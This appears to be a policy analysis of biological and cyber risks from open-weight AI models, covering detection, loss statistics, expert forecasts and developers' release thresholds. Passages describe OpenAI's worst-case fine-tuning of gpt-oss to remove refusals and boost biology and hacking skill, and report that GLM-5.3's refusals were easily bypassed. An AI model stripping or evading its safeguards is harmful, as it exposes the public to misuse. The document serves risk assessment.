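If an attacker gets past screening, the next defense is to notice the outbreak early. Laboratories can test sewage for viruses that infected people shed, including people who never see a doctor. The US wastewater program has covered roughly 40 percent of the population at a cost of about $125 million a year, or less than a dollar per person covered, though the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to cut its budget by around four-fifths. Most of this testing looks for a short list of known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and could pick up a virus nobody was looking for. It operates on a much smaller scale. It also costs more, because the virus of interest may account for a tiny share of the material sequenced.

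An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold in two weeks, so detecting it two weeks sooner would leave health authorities with about a tenth as many infections to contain. They would still have to act on the warning. IPPS found that the outbreaks of 2025 exposed limited early detection and fragmented coordination, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some classes of threat.

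Good masks protect against almost any airborne pathogen, and governments can buy them in advance. In March 2020, US officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require up to 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1 percent of that. Reusable respirators would be cheaper. Buying them for 50 million essential workers at $30 each would cost $1.5 billion. Those workers could then keep hospitals, food supply and power running while everyone else stayed at home, but this would not end the epidemic.

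Cleaner indoor air requires less cooperation, because it protects people whether or not they wear protective equipment. A portable filter for one room costs from under $100 for a homemade version to several hundred dollars. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but it is voluntary unless a building code adopts it. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which inactivate pathogens in occupied rooms, are at an earlier stage, and researchers are still studying how they affect indoor air chemistry.

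How much cleaner air would help depends on how many buildings have it. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If a fraction a of infections happens in treated buildings and treatment prevents a fraction e of those, the number falls to

3 · (1 − a · e)

If half of infections occur in treated buildings and treatment prevents 80 percent of those, each infected person still infects 1.8 others, so the epidemic slows but continues. To bring that number just below one, treatment would have to prevent 90 percent of infections in buildings that account for three-quarters of all infections. No country is close to that, but slower spread would still give vaccine makers more time.

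### Whether defenders need open biological models

Open models have helped most with the design stage. Hie and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models*, used openly available models to suggest changes to seven antibodies, including some against Ebola and the COVID-19 virus. They tested 20 or fewer variants of each, which a small laboratory could do. Binding strength improved up to sevenfold in four antibodies that were already well developed and up to 160-fold in three that were less developed.

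There are similar results for vaccines and diagnostics. VaxSeer, an MIT system that IPPS gives as an example of useful AI, predicts which influenza strains a vaccine should target. In its developers' test on ten past seasons, its choices for one major subtype scored better than the World Health Organization's in nine. *Designing sensitive viral diagnostics with machine learning* (Metsky et al., 2022) describes tests designed for 1,933 viral species that infect vertebrates. Most took no more than two hours each to design.

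A design still has to be manufactured and tested before it can be used. German researchers had a working COVID-19 test in January 2020, but the first kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contained a faulty component, and most state laboratories could not use them until late February. Designing another test in two hours would not have fixed the manufacturing fault. Antibodies that bind better also have to go through the same trials and manufacturing as any other drug.

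These successes are also weak evidence about the models that companies argued over in July. Hie and colleagues used specialized models that predict properties of proteins, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are general models that can advise a novice on laboratory work. If the general models proved dangerous, a government could restrict their open release while still allowing it for specialized models like those behind the antibody results.

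Developers of specialized models can also leave out the most dangerous data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. IFP reports that researchers have since used Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. But the exclusion hinders people developing vaccines and antibodies, who need good predictions about the excluded viruses and would need an unfiltered model to get them.

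Vetted access could supply it. Wittmann and colleagues put their sensitive data behind a system that checks who is requesting them and why. According to IFP, Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that a researcher could obtain once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI platforms. Laboratories that handle dangerous live viruses already need biosafety approval in many countries, so checking them again for model access should add little work.

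Other defenders would find vetting harder to pass. A computational group may have no laboratory and so no approval to show, and a public health institute in a poor country may be unknown to an American company or lose its access in a diplomatic dispute. These groups have the best case for open weights, particularly if vaccine production spreads beyond rich countries as the 100 Days Mission intends. A vetting system that took months to approve them would be too slow for an outbreak, so they would need access before one began.

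## Loss records and expert forecasts of harm

Biological defenses are slow, and how much that matters depends on how much harm gets past them. Records of epidemics go back more than two thousand years, and data on cyber incidents go back a few decades. These records include no epidemic that someone started with the help of an AI model, so forecasters combine past losses with guesses about who would attack. Both kinds of harm are heavy-tailed, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones.

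### Why an average can miss most of the harm

Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α

Here u is the smallest event in the data, and the exponent α determines how quickly larger events become rare. If α is 2, events ten times as large are 100 times rarer, so the largest events add little to the expected total. If α is 0.7, events ten times as large are only about five times rarer, and each tenfold range of sizes adds about twice as much to the expected total as the range below it. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless something limits how large an event can be.

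Suppose epidemics killing at least 1,000 people follow this law with an α of 0.7, and that none can kill more than the world's 8 billion people. The true mean is then about 270,000 deaths per epidemic. But a historian with records of 100 epidemics has an 85 percent chance of finding none that killed more than 10 million. Epidemics below that size average only about 35,000 deaths, so the historian would probably underestimate the mean by a factor of about eight.

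Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate varies within ordinary limits even though its death toll does not. Because growth is exponential, small differences in the rate lead to large differences in the size of the outbreak. Over 80 days, an outbreak that doubles every five days grows about 65,000-fold, while one that doubles every four days grows about a million-fold.

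### What past epidemics imply

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, their estimates imply a tail exponent of about 0.62, which would make the mean infinite if the population were unlimited. They therefore capped deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. With the cap, the mean for these large epidemics is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the records. The capped mean for all 72 epidemics is 7 million.

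Only about 25 epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, and the margin of error is wide enough to include exponents above 1, for which the mean would be finite even without a cap. To check whether bad historical data could explain the result, Cirillo and Taleb varied each death toll by up to 20 percent in 10,000 copies of the data, and they reached the same conclusion. But 20 percent is a small allowance for the errors in ancient chronicles.

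Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that the same data also fit a log-normal distribution well, which has a long tail but always a finite mean. In Cirillo and Taleb's tests, simulated epidemics drawn from this distribution looked just like the real ones. The power law did equally well only for the 21 largest epidemics, each with more than 350,000 deaths. The fitted exponent also kept rising as Corral left out more of the smaller epidemics, as it would for log-normal data.

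Corral's fitted curve, cut off at 7.7 billion deaths, has a mean of about 11 million deaths per epidemic. This is higher than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million, so a finite mean does not imply a smaller danger. On either curve, the expected toll is well above the historical average and depends on extrapolating to events larger than any on record.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found a similar exponent, 0.71, for epidemics since 1600, though they measured each epidemic's intensity instead of its total deaths. They estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied between 0.11 and 0.89 percent over that period. At today's rate, one would occur every 879 years on average, although other copies of the abstract give 400 years. The number of epidemics per year has also varied ninefold, so forecasts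 based on past epidemics are uncertain even for natural outbreaks.

Marani and colleagues' data on past epidemics are a weaker guide to deliberate epidemics. An attacker might choose an unusually severe virus, or might have to settle for one that is easy to make. Righetti notes that the forecasters in a larger survey, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than those data suggest. Most of the estimates he compared put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding events above 100 million deaths lowers the range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

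### Stolen identities, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Cyber losses have a tail of nearly the same shape. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. Above about 70,000 stolen identities, incident sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The distribution was the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and stayed the same while the number of incidents rose steeply until mid-2006. Eling and Wirfs (2019) studied what cyber incidents cost companies, and they too had to model extreme losses separately from everyday ones.

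When the exponent is below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of incidents, because each additional incident is another chance of an enormous one. Under Maillart and Sornette's formula, doubling the number of breaches typically multiplies the number of stolen identities by about 2.6. They also infer that once thieves are inside an organization, taking many records is hardly more work than taking a few. An AI model that doubled the number of successful break-ins could therefore more than double the damage, even if it gave thieves no help after they got in.

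Losses from the largest thefts had a ceiling that rose with the size of the organization. NotPetya had no such ceiling because it spread by itself from one company to the next. Russian military hackers hid this destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017, and the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. One of the tools it used to spread was EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built and that a group of hackers published in April 2017. EternalBlue is a useful precedent for publishing an offensive capability that nobody can withdraw. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many defenders still had not installed it three months later. NotPetya also reached some patched machines by reusing passwords it found on infected ones.

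The security company CrowdStrike caused an outage on a similar scale by accident. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The insurer Parametrix estimated that this cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Like NotPetya, the outage began with a software update. Automatic updates shorten the patch lag, but they also let one intruder or one mistake reach millions of machines at once.

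Most victims recovered quickly. CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows customers' sensors were back online within a week. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

### Comparing lives with money

The size of the losses, not the shape of the tail, gives a reason to set a lower release threshold for biology, since the exponents for epidemics and data theft are very close. If thieves stole the identity of everyone on Earth and each theft cost $100, the total would be $800 billion. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, so this loss would be equivalent to about 91,000 deaths, and NotPetya to about 1,100. The average epidemic in his model kills 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion.

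Applying an American value to lives all over the world is crude, but a much lower value would not reverse the comparison with NotPetya. The value chosen matters more in a comparison with the worst cyber events that insurers can imagine. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that a major attack on a payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. The top of that range is not far below the cost of Righetti's average epidemic. But NotPetya cost less than a third of a percent of the central figure, so the Lloyd's scenario is far outside experience, whereas COVID-19 killed many more than 2.5 million people.

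Cyber harm is also easier to recover from than biological harm, because companies can rebuild their networks but deaths are irreversible. A cyberattack that cut a region's power for months would be an exception, because people would die and a figure for lost output would understate the harm.

The likely attackers also differ. A state was behind NotPetya, whereas the main fear in biology is of amateurs, who gain most from an open release. This difference supports a lower threshold for biology more strongly than the loss curves do. But the argument holds only if cyber catastrophes remain the work of states, and a model that builds exploits cheaply could let a small criminal group carry out an attack like NotPetya.

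### What forecasters expect in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

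Most participants did not expect AI to do that well until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the test in April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already 1.5 percent by then.

There are good reasons not to take these estimates so literally. The experts gave a lower risk, 1.25 percent, for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus than for the written-test scenario. Yet making the virus would be a far more dangerous ability than scoring well on a test. The experts may have treated the test result as a sign of wider progress, but their answers still suggest that they did not judge the two scenarios consistently.

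In another survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the novice trial in Cambridge before its results were known. The median forecast was that 27 percent of participants with AI models and 12 percent of those without would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40 and 30 percent. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would pass the written test, but overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

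The 65 people who answered again after seeing the results lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. By then o3 had matched the virologists, so the lower estimate suggests that a score on the written test was a poor reason to raise the risk estimate fivefold. Better evidence would have raised it: their median estimate would be 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without.

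Individual answers varied widely around these medians. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after participants saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so some of the later agreement may reflect people moving toward the group. The estimates cover accidents as well as attacks, so the baseline is not the risk of bioterrorism alone. Publishing a model's weights might have little effect on the risk of a leak from a professional laboratory.

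The 2025 survey also asked about safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, two measures together reduced the median risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, close to the baseline of 0.3 percent. The measures were mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, and a requirement that frontier models have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. A world with open frontier models would have only the screening, so the 0.4 percent figure doesn't show that screening makes open release safe.

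### From probabilities to deaths

These surveys estimate the chance of an epidemic above a certain size but not how many people would die. An increase in the annual chance from 0.3 to 1.5 percent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people. The figure is 30,000 if each kills 2.5 million, which is Righetti's average, and 360,000 if each is on the scale that Greenblatt assigns to COVID-19.

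Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is also a comparison between two worlds, one where open models significantly help amateurs and one where only well-protected closed models can. The estimate did not lead him to oppose releasing such open models.

| Estimate | Added chance per year | Deaths per epidemic | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 0.3 points (implied) | 30 million | 100,000 |
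| Righetti | 0.9 points | 2.5 million | 12,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 1.2 points | over 100,000 | no estimate |

Greenblatt estimates the smallest added chance but the most deaths, because he assumes a much worse epidemic. Righetti's figures do not multiply exactly because he simulated many combinations of his inputs and reported the middle result.

That choice hides much of the tail, because Righetti's total of 14,000 deaths a year with AI is a median. Half of his simulations came out higher, some of them far higher. The mean is more appropriate for a decision about release, since decision-makers should count the full size of any huge loss they risk. If his uncertainty is roughly log-normal, his 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies a mean of about 80,000. The same calculation gives about 9,000 without AI, so the increase is about 70,000 deaths a year,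 much closer to Greenblatt's figure than to 12,000. Using this mean in the earlier break-even example would lower biology's break-even level from 0.56 to about 0.23.

### How many people would try

Righetti's model estimates how many people could make a virus and get past practical obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police. In his scenario, AI raises this number about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists are.

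Righetti assumes that 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to start an epidemic in a given year, and 0.03 in a million science graduates, a rate he doubles in the AI scenario. He assumes that about one release in five would grow into an epidemic. With his 1.05 percent yearly chance of an epidemic, that implies about one capable attempt every 19 years.

Very little evidence supports the 0.03 figure. Righetti found about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million people per year. Known plots against US presidents suggest about 0.1. Estimates based on how many people hold relevant extreme beliefs go as low as 0.00002, while some forecasters gave answers as high as 100, a five-million-fold difference. Righetti's own 90 percent range for science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3, so the harm expected from that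 group could vary a hundredfold even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

Public records may also miss many attempts. There have been about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. But ricin does not spread from person to person, and people who want to poison a particular person may have no interest in causing an epidemic.

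An AI model could also affect how many people are willing to attack. A person who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates willing to attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Greenblatt worries that publicity from early attacks could similarly inspire imitators, as it seems to have done with mass shootings.

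Most of the experts in the 2025 survey worked in biology or medicine, and biologists have no special knowledge of how often people want to commit mass murder. Anterola and colleagues recommend including people who work in biodefense and specialists in biological weapons, who can judge whether a threat scenario is realistic. The experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's inputs gave combined ranges mostly similar to his, but they had read his draft first, so this was not independent confirmation. Some individuals' 90 percent ranges did not overlap.

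### Forecasts for cyber

No comparable surveys exist for cyber catastrophes. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) recorded whether AI had affected each step of attack and defense only in research or also in practice. They found that criminals already used AI widely to deceive people, while most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations. They found no demonstrated effect on writing and deploying fixes. From this and other asymmetries, they argued that AI would probably favor attackers in the short term, although giving defenders early access could help reverse this.

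Their evidence predates Project Glasswing, so it is out of date on defense. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found a decline, mostly in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public, which is consistent with defenders finding more of these flaws first. But these defenders had early access to a closed model, so the result is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for open release.

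Some researchers are trying to quantify cyber risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a process in which experts estimate how different levels of AI capability would change each part of an attack scenario. They give a best guess and a range for each, then discuss and revise their answers. Language models playing the role of experts form a second panel. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that checking such estimates against reality is an unsolved problem and that groups of human experts also disagree with each other.

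Forecasts of cyber harm rest on different fragile assumptions about how much AI would improve attackers' success and how far the worst attack could spread. Attackers' willingness is not in doubt, because many thousands of criminals already attack computers for money. Incident records help in estimating AI's effect on attackers' success but are of little use in estimating how far the worst attack could spread, since even a thousand ordinary breaches would not reveal the chance of a $3.5 trillion loss.

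Righetti's 12,000 added deaths are valued at about $105 billion a year. A release would cause equal cyber harm if it led to about ten more attacks on the scale of NotPetya every year, or raised the yearly chance of the central Lloyd's scenario by 3 percentage points. For the mean of 70,000 added deaths, it would take about 60 more such attacks a year or an increase of 17 points. Many smaller crimes could also add up to $105 billion, but that total is more than six times the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime center in 2024.

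Governments and insurers would probably notice cyber losses of that size within a year or two. In biology, even if Righetti's estimate of a 1.05 percent yearly chance of such an epidemic is correct, there is an 81 percent chance that none would occur in 20 years.

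## Release decisions and published thresholds

Developers have to assess a model's biological risk before they publish the weights, because they can't wait for an epidemic to find out whether the model made one more likely. They can test the model and state in advance how much capability would be too much. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 a year later are the two best-documented cases of a developer weighing these dangers before making a model downloadable.

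### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

Developers had usually estimated the risk of open release by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore took a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model and trained it further to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with expert skill in machine learning and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

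The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes the trainer wants, and rewarded gpt-oss for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not decline.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it public and private sets of biology questions. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High," the second-highest level on its risk scale. The modified model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols.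 On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival, with web search.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It also rarely used the web browser. It usually failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges.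 An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code offline, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The modified model was no better overall than o3, so it was below High in both domains. In biology, the team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, and on most tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. The team concluded that release might add a little biological capability, but not much beyond what anyone could already download. In cybersecurity, the team compared the model only with o3, because no released model was close to High. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

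The model passed by a wide margin in cybersecurity and a narrow one in biology. It scored zero on the simulated networks in cybersecurity. In biology it roughly matched o3 on the outside tests, and a month earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues set no separate safety margin for each domain, so the narrow pass counted as much as the wide one. If the break-even level is lower in biology, the narrow pass deserved more scrutiny.

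They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. But they used simple tools and few training examples, none of them of real zero-day flaws, so a later attacker may get more out of the model. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss. This seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. It was a much milder measure than the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues found durable.

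### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained it for this by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, while selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

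Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that Z.ai next widened access through its own servers and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Three of the contributors work at Z.ai, and they present the release as a model for others. Neither account gives the evaluation results or the number of partners. Any changes Z.ai made to the model's refusals during that time did not stop Fasano and colleagues from later getting around them in most attempts with simple techniques.

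Two weeks is very short for a defender-first window. At the earlier rates of 2.7 a year for software defenders deploying a fix and 2 a year for attackers finding a substitute, Commey's formula gives defenders about a 10 percent chance of finishing first within two weeks. Their chance rises to about 51 percent with the 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues found best for another model. Anthropic's partners had already had four months with Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3's own partners had time for little more than an initial look.

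Neither Axios nor Tse and colleagues mention any biological test of GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have run one privately, but its public reasons for the delay were about cybersecurity. It had some reason to check, because GLM-5.2 had readily answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions. If GLM-5.3 had turned out to be dangerous in biology, a two-week delay would not have been enough, and Z.ai would have had to withhold the weights for much longer or train a new model without the dangerous knowledge.

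### The wording in each domain

Several developers have published the capability levels at which they would add protections or stop. The current documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The table lists the main triggers, with OpenAI's wording as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

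| Level | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, without human help | Model lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
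| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | No threshold | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | No threshold | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" required |
| Meta, High | Model could "substantially contribute" to, for example, a cheaper attack causing mass casualties or significant financial loss | Model could "substantially contribute" to, for example, the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to less skilled people |

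OpenAI's models reached High in biology before they did in cyber. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, when its cyber skills were still well below that level. Its models' cyber skills then improved quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI began planning as if each new model might be High in cyber, and it gave GPT-5.5 that rating in April 2026.

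OpenAI's first public warning that a model might reach Critical, the level above High, concerned only cyber. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that early tests of a coming model, Astra, were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. An earlier generation of models had been rated High in biology, but those ratings were partly precautionary. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

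Anthropic changed its upper biological threshold after its models began to approach it. The earlier wording referred to "significant" help for expert-backed teams. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in a document published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April, conceded that many models already met a literal reading of this. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on May 26. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The new wording describes the danger more precisely, but it is hard to test whether a model meets it without attempting the work.

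The same policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a level, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, it limited the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with GPT-5.5, whose High rating led to new safeguards and a program for vetted users, even though it completed AISI's 32-step attack only twice in ten attempts, compared with six times for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acted cautiously, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot check such a decision against a standard or predict the next one.

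Meta uses one decision rule for both domains. If a model is rated High in either, Meta will deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower." The rule covers open and closed releases alike, but safeguards that users can remove provide much less protection in an open release. A High rating in either domain should therefore usually prevent an open-weight release unless Meta can remove the capability from the model. Meta's list also includes only harms that are immediate or have no feasible remedy. This criterion fits a pandemic better than most cyberattacks, though the list includes large-scale fraud.

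### Whether "High" means equal harm

OpenAI defines its High level differently in biology and cyber. In biology, it depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model could qualify without adding anything to what people can download today. In cyber, it depends on what the model can do, with no comparison to other tools. Google DeepMind comes closer to a common measure. Its September 2025 framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, bases the threshold in both domains on whether the model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale," though it doesn't quantify "severe."

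Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm AI would add to cybercrime. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide. On their assumptions, letting the public use a model like Mythos Preview through an ordinary online service would add $67.9 billion a year. About 73 percent of this comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, and the remaining $18.25 billion from more capable attackers. They expect open release to be worse, because people can copy the model and strip its safeguards.

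For biology, they estimate neither the number of attempts nor the deaths per attack. Righetti's model can roughly stand in for the missing estimates, because his scenario, in which AI helps many science graduates make a virus, resembles OpenAI's High level. His estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year, valued at about $105 billion, is close to the cyber figure, but his mean of about 70,000 deaths would be valued at around $610 billion, nine times the cyber figure.

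This comparison is rough. The cyber estimate scales with its $500 billion starting point, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it omits all benefits to defenders. Mythos Preview is also well above the lower edge of High, so a model that barely qualifies would do less harm. A lower starting point, the omitted benefits and Mythos Preview's position above the threshold all suggest that High-level help is more harmful in biology than in cyber, though a higher starting point would suggest the opposite. OpenAI's wording doesn't ensure that the harms are equal.

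Based on their cyber analysis, Anterola and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a developer should add safeguards once its model can complete the 32-step network attack at all within a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the statistical method they choose, a single success is always enough. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives a 95 percent interval that starts at about 0.25 percent. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, would therefore already need safeguards under this standard if its testers used the same budget.

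The proposed biological standard would apply if a model raised an attacker's overall chance of success by a set factor, perhaps two, mainly by helping with the practical stages of an attack. Nobody has the measurements to apply it. A regulator who adopts only standards that testers can already check will therefore restrict models for their cyber skill but not for their biological risk, even if the biological harm is larger.

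Anterola and colleagues compare their cyber estimates with a standard of $1 billion a year, which is 0.2 percent of their cybercrime baseline. This is not a break-even level either. To stay under it, a company would have to cut access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service allows. Few useful security tools would meet the standard if their benefits weren't counted. Anterola and colleagues say it should prompt closer examination, not settle whether to release a model.

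### A lower bar for open weights

Most of these thresholds assume that the developer keeps some control over the model. Tse and colleagues, writing for Z.ai and the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI in November 2026, adapt the thresholds for models that anyone can download. Their main rule is that an open-weight model crosses a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want developers to test what a well-equipped attacker could do with the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

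Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model if the risk would be acceptable even with its safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or limit access to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend release. The red lines for cyber and biology come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the thresholds should be for open-weight models.

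Whether a model crosses a published threshold depends partly on society's resilience, meaning how well it can withstand and recover from the harm. The same model may be acceptable in a country that patches its software quickly and screens DNA orders, but unacceptable elsewhere. Resilience also differs between cybersecurity and biology, and the evidence about patches and vaccines suggests that biology's threshold should be lower for now. This test is hard to apply to open weights because people in every country can download them, and a pandemic that began in the least prepared country would spread to others.

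Another of their rules could work against this. They recommend light checks for open models well below the best closed ones, and the heaviest checks for open models that exceed them. This makes sense for judging marginal risk, but a model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. If closed models are already well past biology's break-even level, an open model a year behind may be past it too.

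They also say that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power. This is only partly reassuring about Amodei's lone amateur, because they acknowledge that an amateur can download a version that a skilled team has already modified.

### Government rules

In 2026 the US government issued an order that designates "covered frontier models" by their cyber capability. Evaluators can test this capability in days, and attackers are already using it. But the test would miss a model that was strong in biology and mediocre at hacking, which is roughly what OpenAI found gpt-oss to be. The US DNA screening policy of November addresses biology, but it applies to DNA suppliers instead of models. This split makes some sense because a government can watch a short list of DNA companies, while cyberattacks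 have no comparable supplier. However, it leaves biology unprotected wherever screening is weak.

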